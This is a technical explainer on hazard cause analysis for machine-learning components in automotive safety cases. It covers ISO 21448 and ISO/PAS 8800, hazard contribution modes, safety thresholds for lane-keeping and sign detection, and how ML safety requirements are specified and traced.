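# Hazard cause analysis for machine-learning safety cases

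## Hazards, causes and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Railway and nuclear plant operators have written safety cases for decades, and makers of cars that steer or brake by themselves now write them too. In hazard cause analysis, engineers establish how each dangerous state of the system could arise, so that the argument can address every route to it. In conventional equipment, most of those routes begin with a broken part or a design error. Machine learning (ML) complicates the analysis because an ML model gets its behaviour from example data rather than from a programmer's rules, and it can produce a dangerous output even when every part works and every written requirement is met.

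In a car's lane-keeping function, for example, a camera behind the windscreen films the road, a trained model estimates the car's distance from the lane boundary on each side, and a controller steers to keep the car between the boundaries. The ML component is the trained model plus its pre-processing (such as cropping and resizing the images) and post-processing (such as smoothing the estimates and rejecting impossible ones). The engineers design the function for motorways with painted markings, by day and night, in dry weather and in rain, and these conditions are its operational design domain.

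The road-vehicle standards define harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. The hazard here is unintended lane departure, which may be fatal beside a lorry but harms nobody on an empty road. A cause is a condition or event that, alone or with others, brings about the hazard. Overestimating the distance to the left boundary is one cause, and the wet road surface that led to the overestimate is another.

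Whoever defines the hazard must decide how far the car has to stray from its lane before the departure counts. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives one possible threshold, under which an automated vehicle must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, decelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) suggests that engineers could compare the push of an unwanted lane-keeping intervention with that of a side gust of wind, which drivers demonstrably cope with.

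### Faults, errors and failures

Much of safety analysis relies on a causal chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is a defect, such as a loose connector or a wrong line of code. When the defective part is used, the system enters an erroneous state, such as a wrong number in memory. A failure occurs if nothing corrects the error and the system stops doing what it should. In the lane-keeping car, a loose camera connector (fault) blanks half the image, the distance estimate is wrong (error), and the car steers over the line (failure). *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) takes this chain from the dependability model of Avizienis and colleagues and uses it to derive two ways to control risk: removing the causes of faults, or stopping faults from producing hazardous errors.

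Khlaaf warns that terms such as "error" and "fault" have no consistent meaning across standards, and adopts definitions from a software vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. In that vocabulary, an error can be a human action with an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, so the error comes before the fault. The rest of this account instead follows the dependability model, in which the fault comes first.

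Now suppose that no part is loose or broken. The written requirement allows the distance estimate an average error of at most 0.10 metres (all numbers here are illustrative). In 99% of frames the estimate is off by 0.05 metres. In the other 1%, all on wet roads at night, the model mistakes a shiny tar seam for the lane marking and the estimate is off by 2 metres. The average error is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 2, or about 0.07 metres, so the component passes. But three seconds of wet tar at 25 frames per second produces 75 wrong estimates in a row, and the car leaves its lane. A search for broken parts or departures from the written requirement would find neither.

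Part of the trouble is that nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image. Burton instead states the safety requirement as a contract:

∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every input *i* in the set *I* of possible inputs, the output *M(i)* must satisfy the guarantee *G* if the assumptions *A* hold. In an illustrative lane-keeping example, *A* is that the camera is clean and the markings are visible, and *G* is that the estimate lies within 0.2 metres of the truth. Engineers cannot check every possible image, so they estimate the share of inputs for which the guarantee holds, weighted by how often each input occurs, and compare it with an agreed minimum. Burton points out that nobody can fully characterise those weights for a system as complex as automated driving. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data ultimately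 specify what an ML component should do, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) nevertheless argues for keeping the old chain from fault to failure. ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for functional safety, meaning safety from malfunctioning electronics. The paper accepts that some faults are specific to ML, such as a poor network topology, learning algorithm or training set. But it argues that they all lead to a wrong output for some input, which is how most ordinary software fails, so the usual failure analysis applies. That seems right about the failures, but the faults are harder to identify. A training set with few wet roads is faulty only relative to a rule about how many it should contain, and often nobody wrote such a rule.

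ISO 21448 acknowledges that such shortcomings could be interpreted as systematic faults. But it treats them separately because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it. The measures in ISO 26262 do little to reduce the risk from a function whose intended behaviour is unsafe.

### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without such faults. ISO notes that these concerns are particularly relevant to ML. The standard distinguishes two kinds of insufficiency.

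A specification insufficiency (ISO's term is "insufficiency of specification") is a missing, incomplete or wrong requirement, so a system can meet its specification and still be unsafe. In ISO's example, a cruise control's specification of following distance is incomplete, which leaves the car too close to the vehicle in front. The average-error requirement above is another example because it sets no limit on a run of large errors.

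A performance insufficiency is a limit in what a component can do that leads to wrong outputs under some conditions, even though no part is broken. One example is a sensor's limited range. Another is the lane-keeping model's inability to tell a wet tar seam from a painted line, which would remain a performance insufficiency even if the requirement were corrected.

Either kind of insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition leads to hazardous behaviour. ISO describes an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, and the insufficiency is inaccurate perception. For lane keeping, the trigger is the wet seam under headlights. Misuse can also be a trigger, for instance when a driver switches the function on in a street it was not meant for. A driver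 falling asleep is not a trigger, because sleep does not make the car drift, but it does stop the driver from correcting the drift.

ISO calls an insufficiency or a trigger "potential" until somebody has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, and most entries in a new cause analysis are potential. An insufficiency is "single-point" if it leads to the hazardous behaviour directly, which depends on the car's architecture. If the car also computes its lane position from a map, and the controller acts only when map and camera agree, the camera's weakness is a "multiple-point" insufficiency, because it produces a departure only in combination with a second error.

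A single road condition can play two roles that are easy to confuse in the analysis. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) separates conditions that affect a system's inputs from conditions that determine whether hazardous behaviour ends in harm. Rain does both for the lane-keeping car, because reflections corrupt the image and low grip makes recovery harder. Of these two effects, only the reflections belong among the causes of the wrong estimate.

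### The causal model of ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification that tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It includes a causal model for the sources of insufficiencies in AI systems. Developers use the model to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. Clause 6.7 sets out the model under three headings: a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their impact on safety.

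The AI error is in the middle of the causal chain. In *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar for engineers, Mickle and Nelson (2025) quote the specification's definition of AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors caused by faults or functional insufficiencies. The term "functional insufficiency" covers both kinds described in ISO 21448. The same wrong distance estimate can therefore arise in two ways. A memory chip can fail or the software around the model can have a bug, or the hardware and software can work correctly while the model's learned behaviour is inadequate for the road ahead. In either case, the car then behaves hazardously, and harm may follow.

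Mickle and Nelson list three classes of root causes of insufficiencies: problems with data, such as the collection strategy; problems with design, such as the optimisation of the model's parameters; and gaps in the specification of requirements. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) make much the same division in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, where they apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates battery charge. They trace AI errors to safety requirements, datasets or model design and match the remedy to the cause, so a gap in the data calls for a change to the dataset.

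*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies the specification to a traffic-sign detector. It covers only functional insufficiencies and assumes that other work covers hardware failures and faults in the execution platform. Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles for the vehicle, then uses that number and the vehicle's braking performance to derive requirements for the detector. It must detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. Hawkins then converts these requirements into a target that ML engineers can train against, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The detector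 must meet the target across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

Root causes of all three classes are easy to find in the case, though Hawkins does not sort them this way:

- **Requirements.** A single score can hide a weakness in one of the things it combines, and Hawkins accordingly asks for a justification that 0.90 really satisfies the original requirements. The requirement on false alarms has a problem of its own. Where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". That could mean that at least 99% of such frames must be free of false alarms. It could also mean that a phantom sign is acceptable so long as the detector's stated confidence stays at or below 99%.
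- **Data.** The roughly 52,000 images come from German roads, while the vehicle will drive in the UK with a different camera. Too few images show heavy rain. The developers remove the irrelevant signs, check that the cameras are comparable and add synthetic rain.
- **Design.** The chosen family of detectors, YOLO, generalises poorly to open roads, so the developers add training techniques to compensate.

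In the final tests, the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to an artificial haze level of 0.5. Beyond that level it has a known performance insufficiency, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developers to report such limits to the team responsible for the wider vehicle.

Errors need to be classified by safety impact because an error rate does not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. Suppose a car approaches Hawkins's stop sign at 20 metres per second with a camera running at 25 frames per second (illustrative figures). It covers the last 80 metres in four seconds, or 100 frames. If the detector misses the sign in five scattered frames, it scores 95% and the misses cause no harm. But a detector that found nineteen signs in every frame and the twentieth in none would also score 95%, and it would send the car through a junction without stopping. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that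 a momentary error is usually harmless because the car can compensate by braking harder later, but a particular pattern of errors over time can be hazardous. They therefore specify dangerous errors by both duration and size.

The vocabulary may still change. ISO moved the 2024 document to its revision stage in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, it added to its programme *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define terms and concepts for a new series of standards.

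### Three stages at which causes arise

To look for causes systematically, it helps to follow the order in which people build the component.

The specification stage sets what the ML component must do, where and how well. In lane keeping, a hazard can arise from this stage if the requirements cover only white markings, because temporary yellow lines override the white ones at roadworks. A model that meets those requirements perfectly will steer the car along the wrong line there.

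The learning stage covers collecting and labelling data, and training, selecting and testing the model. At this stage, the cause might be that the training images were collected only from May to September, so they show hardly any wet roads at night.

In the implementation stage, engineers convert the trained model into software running on its hardware and integrate it into the system. Suppose the component reports the distance to the lane line from the camera, at the middle of the car, but the controller treats this as the distance from the tyre. The car crosses the line even though the estimate is accurate, because the controller overestimates the tyre's distance from the line by about 0.9 metres (illustrative).

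Triggering conditions occur in operation rather than in any of these stages. The same wet night can expose a missing requirement in one car and insufficient data in another.

Published methods divide the analysis into different phases. Hawkins goes from requirements to system design, then to data, then to building the model, and treats verification as a separate phase. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle as iterative, with safety requirements derived early and revised when insufficiencies are found in operation. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model, while ISO 26262 covers pre-processing that contains no AI, even when both are part of the same AI system. An analyst who follows only one standard could therefore miss a cause in the image-resizing code that runs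 just before the model.

### Drawing the argument

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and a reader can easily lose track of which evidence supports which claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument as a diagram; ISO lists the account of it by Kelly and Weaver in the bibliography of ISO 21448. Rectangles hold claims, which the notation calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, the reasoning that breaks a claim into smaller ones. Circles hold references to evidence, and boxes with rounded ends hold context, such as definitions and operating conditions. A small diagram for lane keeping would have these elements, from top to bottom:

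- A rectangle: "The ML component's contribution to unintended lane departure is acceptably low."
- To its side, a rounded box: the definition of the operational design domain.
- Below, a parallelogram: "Argue over each identified cause."
- Below that, two rectangles side by side: "Distance errors on wet roads at night stay within safe limits" and "The controller and the ML component measure distance from the same point."
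- Under each rectangle, a circle: a report of tests on wet roads at night, and the record of an integration test.

Arrows with solid heads run down from each claim to what supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head links the top claim to its context.

The argument depends mostly on the step in the parallelogram. If the analysts identified only two of ten causes, both lower claims could be true and the top one false. A complete diagram would therefore also include a claim that the list of causes is adequate, with the cause analysis as evidence. Hawkins builds the sign detector's argument in five fragments as the work proceeds. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, supplies ready-made argument patterns in GSN.

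### Working back from the hazard and forward from the fault

Deductive analysis starts from the hazard and works back to its causes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima do this formally by deriving the weakest precondition for a hazardous vehicle behaviour, which is the least demanding condition on a component's errors that would still produce the behaviour. As a rough illustration, if a lane-keeping car is 0.9 metres from the line and its controller moves it towards the line at 0.3 metres per second, the car leaves the lane only if an overestimate goes uncorrected for at least three seconds. The analyst then looks for whatever could sustain such an error. Burton describes a simpler use, which is to trace a failure found in validation back to its underlying causes.

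Inductive analysis starts from a possible fault or insufficiency and works forward to its effects. Skoglund and colleagues treat their battery estimator as a sensor and start from the typical ways sensors fail: values out of range, a constant offset, a signal stuck at a plausible value, and oscillation. They then deliberately disturb the model's inputs and observe how it fails.

The best-known techniques are fault tree analysis, which is deductive, and failure mode and effects analysis, which is inductive. Khlaaf considers both unsuitable for AI, because engineers developed them for hardware parts that fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software and models fail systematically. Skoglund and colleagues think analysts can reuse or enhance them. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Khlaaf's objection applies most strongly to the use of failure rates and to part-by-part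 analysis. It applies less to using a tree or table to organise a search for causes, provided that the search also covers the behaviour of the whole system.

Working back from hazards and working forward from deviations each miss problems that the other can find. An analyst working back finds only the causes of hazards already on the list. Analysts working forward usually take one deviation at a time, so they miss combinations such as a wet seam together with an outdated map. For example, a distance estimate might stick at a plausible value. An analyst who works back from lane departure may well find this fault, but may then take reassurance from a separate warning that alerts the driver when the car nears the line. An analyst who starts from the stuck value and traces every use of it discovers that the warning uses the same estimate, so the driver gets no alert when the car runs straight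 on towards the line at a bend.

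## Deciding which model outputs can lead to a hazard

Lane departure is a hazard in how the car moves, but the trained model only outputs numbers. Before analysts look for the causes of a bad estimate, they have to work out how wrong the estimates must be, and for how long, to take the car out of its lane.

### From camera to steering

The system boundary separates the equipment that the safety case covers from the surroundings that analysts take as given. For lane keeping, the boundary encloses the camera, the ML component, the controller and the steering motor. The road, the weather, other vehicles and the driver lie outside. If analysts drew the boundary around the trained model alone, the analysis would include no steering or lane, and so no hazard. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, therefore distinguish safety claims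 from performance claims. A safety claim holds only for a particular system, a role within that system, an environment and a set of hazards.

Inside the boundary, the signal takes this path:

1. The camera films the road at 25 frames per second.
2. Pre-processing crops and resizes each image.
3. The trained model estimates the distance to the lane boundary on each side.
4. Post-processing smooths the estimates and rejects impossible ones.
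5. The controller works out a steering command from the estimates.
6. The steering motor turns the wheels, and the car moves sideways.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the ML component, so its output is the output of step 4. If post-processing rejects a wild estimate, that estimate never reaches the controller.

The model's output also affects its later inputs, because the car's new position changes the next image. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin et al., 2023) models driving this way, with each command helping to determine the surroundings at the next time step. One error can therefore lead to others. Once the car has drifted off-centre, the camera records the road from a position that the training images may hardly cover.

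Analysts have to trace the path from model output to hazard again for each vehicle hazard. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount et al., 2018) identifies five vehicle-level safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements for a generic lane-centring system.

### A tolerance for the distance estimate

Let *d(t)* be the true distance from the left tyre to the left boundary at time *t*, and *d̂(t)* the component's estimate. The lateral error is

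e(t) = d̂(t) − d(t)

When the error is positive, the car is closer to the line than the controller's input indicates. When it is negative, the controller moves the car towards the opposite line. The analysts can now restate unintended lane departure as a condition on the output: |e(t)| stays above 0.10 metres for at least 0.5 seconds.

Those two numbers and the following derivation are illustrative. In the narrowest lane of the operational design domain, a centred car has 0.45 metres between its tyre and the line. Gusts, ruts and imprecise steering can use up 0.30 metres of that, which leaves 0.15 metres for errors in the estimate. A lasting error shifts the car by about the size of the error, so a limit of 0.10 metres leaves a margin of about 0.05 metres. A brief error may be much larger, but the controller never moves the car sideways faster than 0.3 metres per second, so the car moves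 at most 0.15 metres in half a second.

At 25 frames per second, it takes 13 consecutive bad frames to exceed the tolerance. Twelve bad frames, one good one and twelve more would stay within it, although the car could have moved nearly 0.3 metres by then. The engineers could close this gap by also allowing no more than 12 bad frames in any two seconds. Even then, a brief large error on top of a lasting small one could use up the margin.

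Simulation can find such combinations. Sharifi and colleagues search for the "hazard boundary", where combinations of driving scenario and component behaviour change from safe to unsafe. Their algorithm evolves one population of scenarios and another of component behaviours, and evaluates pairs drawn from the two by simulating the drive. In tests with the Pylot driving software and the CARLA simulator, it found significantly more distinct stretches of the boundary than random search or a standard genetic algorithm. The boundary is probabilistic, partly because the simulator moves pedestrians at random and partly because similar inputs can produce very different outputs. In lane keeping, an error just under 0.10 metres may therefore still be unsafe, so the engineers need some margin around that figure.

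As with the stop-sign detector, average test accuracy does not separate harmless errors from dangerous ones, and it can rank a more dangerous model above a safer one. Suppose two models each process an hour of driving, or 90,000 frames, and every bad estimate is off by 0.30 metres. Model A is wrong in 9,000 frames, in bursts of five that start two seconds apart. Model B is wrong in 130 frames, in ten unbroken runs of 13. Model B is more accurate, at 99.86% against 90%, but it exceeds the tolerance ten times in the hour, while Model A never does. If the test set consists of separate photographs rather than video, nobody can calculate how long an error lasts.

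### Accuracy, requirement and safety threshold

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) provides a way to classify outputs once a tolerance exists. A hazard contribution mode is a way an ML component's output can bring the wider system into a hazardous state. Analysts identify the mode by comparing the output with three reference lines.

The accuracy bounds lie around the true value or, if there is no true value, around the best value according to the training objective. The requirement is the largest error the specification accepts. An output that falls outside the accuracy bounds but meets the requirement is "not accurate" but operationally acceptable, and an output that does not meet the requirement has "failed". The safety threshold comes from the limits of the whole system, and engineers have to work out the ML component's share of it.

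The table applies these lines to lane keeping, with an illustrative accuracy bound of 0.05 metres, a requirement of at most 0.20 metres in any frame, and the tolerance above as the safety threshold.

| Error | Duration | Accurate? | Meets requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m | 2 s | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.08 m | 2 s | no | yes | yes |
| 0.15 m | 2 s | no | yes | no |
| 0.30 m | 2 s | no | no | no |
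| 0.30 m | 1 frame | no | no | yes |

In the third row, the component meets its specification, but the car may still leave its lane because whoever wrote the requirement did not derive it from the lane width.

Smith and colleagues also include outputs that are accurate but unsafe, which have no row in the table. These can occur when the safety threshold is stricter than the accuracy bound, as in a lane so narrow that it leaves only 0.03 metres for error in the estimate. They can also occur when the model measures precisely from the wrong object.

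### The four modes

Smith and colleagues divide outputs into expected and unexpected performance. Performance is expected if the component does at least as well in operation as it did in validation, on inputs that the system requirements cover. It is unexpected if nobody anticipated the output or saw anything like it in validation. Either kind can be accurate or "with error", which includes both inaccurate and failed outputs, so there are four modes in total.

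Smith and colleagues illustrate the *expected and accurate* mode with a lane-keeping function at roadworks. The training data contained no temporary or removed lane markings. The model detects a removed marking that is still visible and measures the distance to it correctly, so the car strays into the next lane. Suppose, for illustration, that the new left line is 1.0 metre to the right of the old one. A car that keeps 0.90 metres from the old line has its tyre 0.10 metres over the new one, even if the model measures the distance to the old line to within 0.02 metres. Smith and colleagues trace this mode to conditions that the system's safety analysis has already linked to hazards, such as sensor malfunctions or abnormal surroundings. The developers either leave those conditions out of the training and test data, include too few examples, or fail to reflect them in the optimisation.

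In the *expected with error* mode, the same function runs on an ordinary road with normal markings. Small errors from the sensor, its mounting position, the pre-processing and the merging of several sensors' data add up until the lane boundary seems farther away than it is. A steering command meant to keep the car in its lane then takes it out. Deliberate tampering with the input can have the same effect. Smith and colleagues list three plausible causes in development:

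- Poor sampling leaves the training data unbalanced, so they do not show how inputs and outputs relate to the safety threshold.
- The training objective takes too little account of the threshold. An objective that squares each error, for instance, gives a penalty of 0.0081 for an error of 0.09 metres and 0.0121 for 0.11 metres, with no jump at the 0.10 metres that matter.
- Validation does not cover the operating conditions that affect the threshold.

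The example of the *unexpected and accurate* mode is an unmanned aircraft trained to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The model has learned to bank left because this often avoids a collision. But when another aircraft suddenly appears head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the unmanned aircraft banks left while the other aircraft's human pilot correctly banks right, both turn towards the same side and may collide. The model's action was still optimal by its measure of reward. This mode can arise where there is no true answer to compare the output with. It shares the causes of the expected and accurate mode, to which Smith and colleagues add dataset shift, where the data in operation differ from the training data, and insufficient validation. In the aircraft example, the developers may have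 trained the model on an unbalanced set of encounters, or not tested enough collision angles, aircraft types and speeds.

For the *unexpected with error* mode, Smith and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that scores well on average in validation. At night it misses a person in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake. The causes include those of the *expected with error* mode, plus dataset shift and insufficient validation. This case is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes. In other forms of dataset shift, the mix of correct outputs changes, or the relationship between the two does.

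The expected and unexpected modes also need different safety measures. Smith and colleagues think developers can largely prevent the expected modes through better data, objectives and testing. Protecting against the unexpected modes depends more on measures that work during operation, such as a monitor that blocks unsafe outputs or a second, differently built function.

### How the modes differ from failure modes

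A failure mode is a way a part can stop doing what it should, whatever the consequences. Suppose the distance estimate freezes, and the car detects this at once and hands control back to an alert driver. The frozen estimate is a failure mode, but it has not contributed to a lane departure. The removed marking is the reverse case, because the component contributes to the hazard while meeting its requirement. Smith and colleagues therefore intend analysts to use their modes alongside failure mode and effects analysis.

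An analyst can also apply the hazard contribution modes without deciding whether a trained model can have failure modes, because they require only a judgement about whether an output can lead to a hazard. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list of safety specialists, Pai (2023) reported that the question of failure modes was already controversial among the committees writing guidance on AI in aviation. The European aviation regulator had accepted both failure modes and failure rates for ML models in its concept paper. Pai thought this contradicted the regulator's position that software has neither.

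### Telling expected from unexpected

The line between expected and unexpected is hard to apply, even to the published examples. The lane-keeping model's training data contained no examples of removed markings. If the validation data had none either, nobody had seen the output before, so it should count as unexpected. Smith and colleagues call it expected, apparently because removed markings are a known danger that confuses even experienced drivers. But the rules of the air are just as well known, and an analyst who had read them could have foreseen the left turn. The definition is also inconsistent, because it equates expected performance with the required output, while the "expected with error" mode includes outputs that fail the requirement.

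A team cannot list unexpected outputs before deployment, because listing an output makes it expected. If the lane-keeping team has never thought about wet tar seams, the errors these seams cause belong to the unexpected with error mode. They move to the expected mode once somebody adds wet tar seams to the hazard analysis. The label describes what the team knew at a given date, so the record should include that date. The label may also reflect how hard the team looked. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) observe in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that practitioners seldom try to anticipate the hazards of ML products before they occur. A sensible rule is to treat every condition the team can name as expected and demand evidence of prevention, while providing protection in operation for the conditions nobody has named.

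It is easier to decide whether an output is accurate, but the answer depends on what the labellers measured. The estimate at the roadworks is off by 0.02 metres if they measured the distance to the nearest visible marking, but by a metre if they measured the distance to the boundary in force, which would place it among the outputs with error. Burton instead classifies erroneous outputs by the insufficiency behind them and the triggering condition that exposes it. On that approach, the estimate is simply wrong, provided the guarantee refers to the boundary in force. The category of accurate but hazardous outputs is still useful because it prompts analysts to check what the accuracy figure refers to. Without it, they would have no reason to doubt a model tested against the nearest visible marking.

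### Thresholds when the output is a class label

A safety threshold in metres works for a model that outputs a distance, but many models output a label, such as the type of a road sign, and labels have no natural distance between them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that classification may need more complicated regions than a simple range of error, but they treat how to set those regions as out of scope.

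One workable approach is to list the confusions that can lead to a hazard. For road signs, Paterson and colleagues list mixing up 30 and 60 mph limits and reading a stop sign as a give-way sign. Other confusions may be harmless. In an example from Sharifi and colleagues, a car mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian and stops, as it should.

It also matters which class the model mistakes for the other. Suppose the lane-keeping model also labels each marking as "in force" or "removed". If it labels a removed marking as in force, the car follows the wrong line. If it labels a valid marking as removed, the function has no line to follow and hands control back to the driver, which is safer if the driver is ready. The time limit still applies, since a wrong label in a single frame hardly moves the car.

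The analysts then need a tolerable probability for each dangerous confusion. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) breaks a safety target for the whole system down into targets for basic events, which can include particular types of misclassification. This probability is different from the score at which the model switches labels. If the developers require a higher score before the model accepts a marking as in force, it will accept fewer removed markings but reject more valid ones. The safety analysis has to establish how often the car can tolerate each mistake.

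### What later work has done with the idea

Few researchers seem to use the modes by name. The page for *Hazard contribution modes of machine learning components* at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Smith's affiliation on the paper, lists two Scopus citations. Paterson and colleagues do not cite the paper in theirs, which sets out the AMLAS method.

The underlying idea appears in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, where Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) look for hazardous behaviour even in designs that meet every identified safety requirement. Analysts apply guidewords, which are short prompts, to each output in turn. For perception, "less" means that the component detects fewer objects than are present, and "part of" means that it detects only part of an object. They also suggest two new guidewords, "intermittent" and "erroneous but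 credible". The second fits the removed marking well, because a steady estimate of 0.90 metres looks normal and passes through post-processing that rejects only impossible values.

These prompts help analysts identify a dangerous output, but not why the model produces it. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) extends the guideword search to two further levels, the ML development lifecycle and the inside of the model. Its system-level analysis of a robot identifies misclassification as a cause, but the analysts find some of the remedies only when they consider how developers built and trained the model.

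## Finding causes in the specification

Once analysts know which distance errors can take the car out of its lane, they can look for reasons the model might make them. They start with the specification, because a model trained and tested against a wrong requirement will be wrong even if its data and software are good. ISO 21448 would class such a requirement as an insufficiency of specification.

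An ML safety requirement is a requirement on the ML component that engineers derive from a system hazard. Analysts can examine these requirements in four steps:

1. Compare the operational design domain with the roads the car will really use, and list the conditions it leaves out.
2. Trace each ML safety requirement up to a hazard, and each hazard down to at least one requirement.
3. Wherever somebody has rewritten a requirement for the next level of the design, ask what the new wording allows that the old one ruled out.
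4. Try to invent a series of outputs that passes the chosen metric and threshold but still takes the car out of its lane.

### The semantic gap

These steps usually find something, because designers intend more than they can write down. Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call this the semantic gap and say it arises where the normal conditions for a complete specification are absent. *Safe AI* (2022) defines it as the discrepancy between intended and specified functionality, and gives three sources: the complexity and unpredictability of the environment, the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself, and the handover to the system of decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement. For example, a driver who meets two sets of lines at roadworks uses the cones, the fresh paint and the car in front to work out which line applies, and nobody had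 to write down how to do this while people did the steering.

The gap is especially awkward for ML. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of recognising pedestrians. Rules can only partly define what a pedestrian is, so developers train a model on examples instead. But ISO 26262 assumes that engineers have completely specified a component's safety requirements and can verify each refinement against them, and the tasks developers choose ML for fit this assumption worst.

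The 2018 paper rejects treating the training examples as the specification, because a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to them, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so training does not verify the model. The examples may also under-represent dangerous situations, which tend to be rare.

Examples can be inconsistent too. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels matched their first only 81% of the time. Labellers might be no more consistent when deciding whether a half-removed line still counts as a lane marking.

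Partial specification looks like the most practical remedy in the survey. Engineers write down the properties that rules can capture and leave the rest to examples. For lane keeping, they could require that the left and right boundaries never cross and that the lane's width never jumps by a metre between frames. Shahbeigi and Hawkins acknowledge that it is hard to say how much partial specification is enough, and they expect monitoring during operation to cover what the specification misses.

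Manufacturers more often close the gap one case at a time. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a function that recognises sirens and the direction they come from. Each addition makes the vehicle more complex, and there are always more unusual cases.

### Missing operating conditions

The lane-keeping function's operational design domain neither includes nor excludes roadworks. If the engineers exclude them, the car needs a way to recognise roadworks and hand over to the driver in time. If they include them, the component needs a requirement about which markings to follow. Until the description is clear on this, the engineers may provide neither the handover nor the requirement.

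In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) organise this check as a tree of conditions. They begin with one partial domain, such as sunny weather, then add others that differ in at least one condition, such as rain, until the domains together cover everything relevant to the model. They tag conditions they judge irrelevant, such as air temperature, and keep them in the tree so that a reviewer can challenge the decision.

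A team using a tree can still miss combinations of conditions if it varies one condition at a time. *Interaction of road, traffic and environment in the operational design domain* (Cafiso, 2026) studies such conditions together for a camera-based lane support system.

A robustness requirement needs to set a limit as well as name a condition, and "robust in rain" only names the condition. According to the survey, robustness has no agreed formal definition. One proposal it describes is that a model should recognise whatever a human driver could recognise in the same distorted image. That standard would be useful for rain, but less so for removed markings, which also confuse experienced drivers.

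### Tracing requirements in the York case study

The case study by Shahbeigi and colleagues, most of it written at the University of York, follows requirements from a hazard down to a model that detects lane markings. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second in a 3.7-metre lane on a US highway, so it has 0.95 metres to spare on each side when centred. The requirements change form at each level:

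| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The car stays within the safe drivable area in all operating conditions, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | A lateral error above 0.66 m may last at most 143 frames in a row, and the allowed probability of breaking this limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; the system extrapolates from old detections for at most 0.94 s |
| ML component | Limits on position error, false detections, missed markings and how long errors persist |
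| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, average squared position error below "0.66 m" |

Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real.

Shahbeigi and colleagues found an ordinary requirements template inadequate. It produced the sentence "When lane markings are visible, the lane detector SHALL output the detected lane positions", which sets no limit on the size, frequency or duration of errors. Their own template has fields for the context, condition, metric, limit, number of inputs, probability of failure and confidence. An illustrative requirement for the lane-keeping car is: "On wet motorways at night, when a marking is in view, the distance error shall not exceed 0.10 metres for 13 or more consecutive frames, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour." This example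 omits the confidence field, which Shahbeigi and colleagues also leave for later work.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins link the levels of requirements in a table in which every link points to a written justification. Their survey had found few concrete ways to trace ML requirements. One method it describes connects six kinds of model in a matrix but does not explain the connections. They recommend adding "satisfaction arguments", which explain why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. Without that explanation, a reviewer can confirm that a link exists but has no reasoning to challenge.

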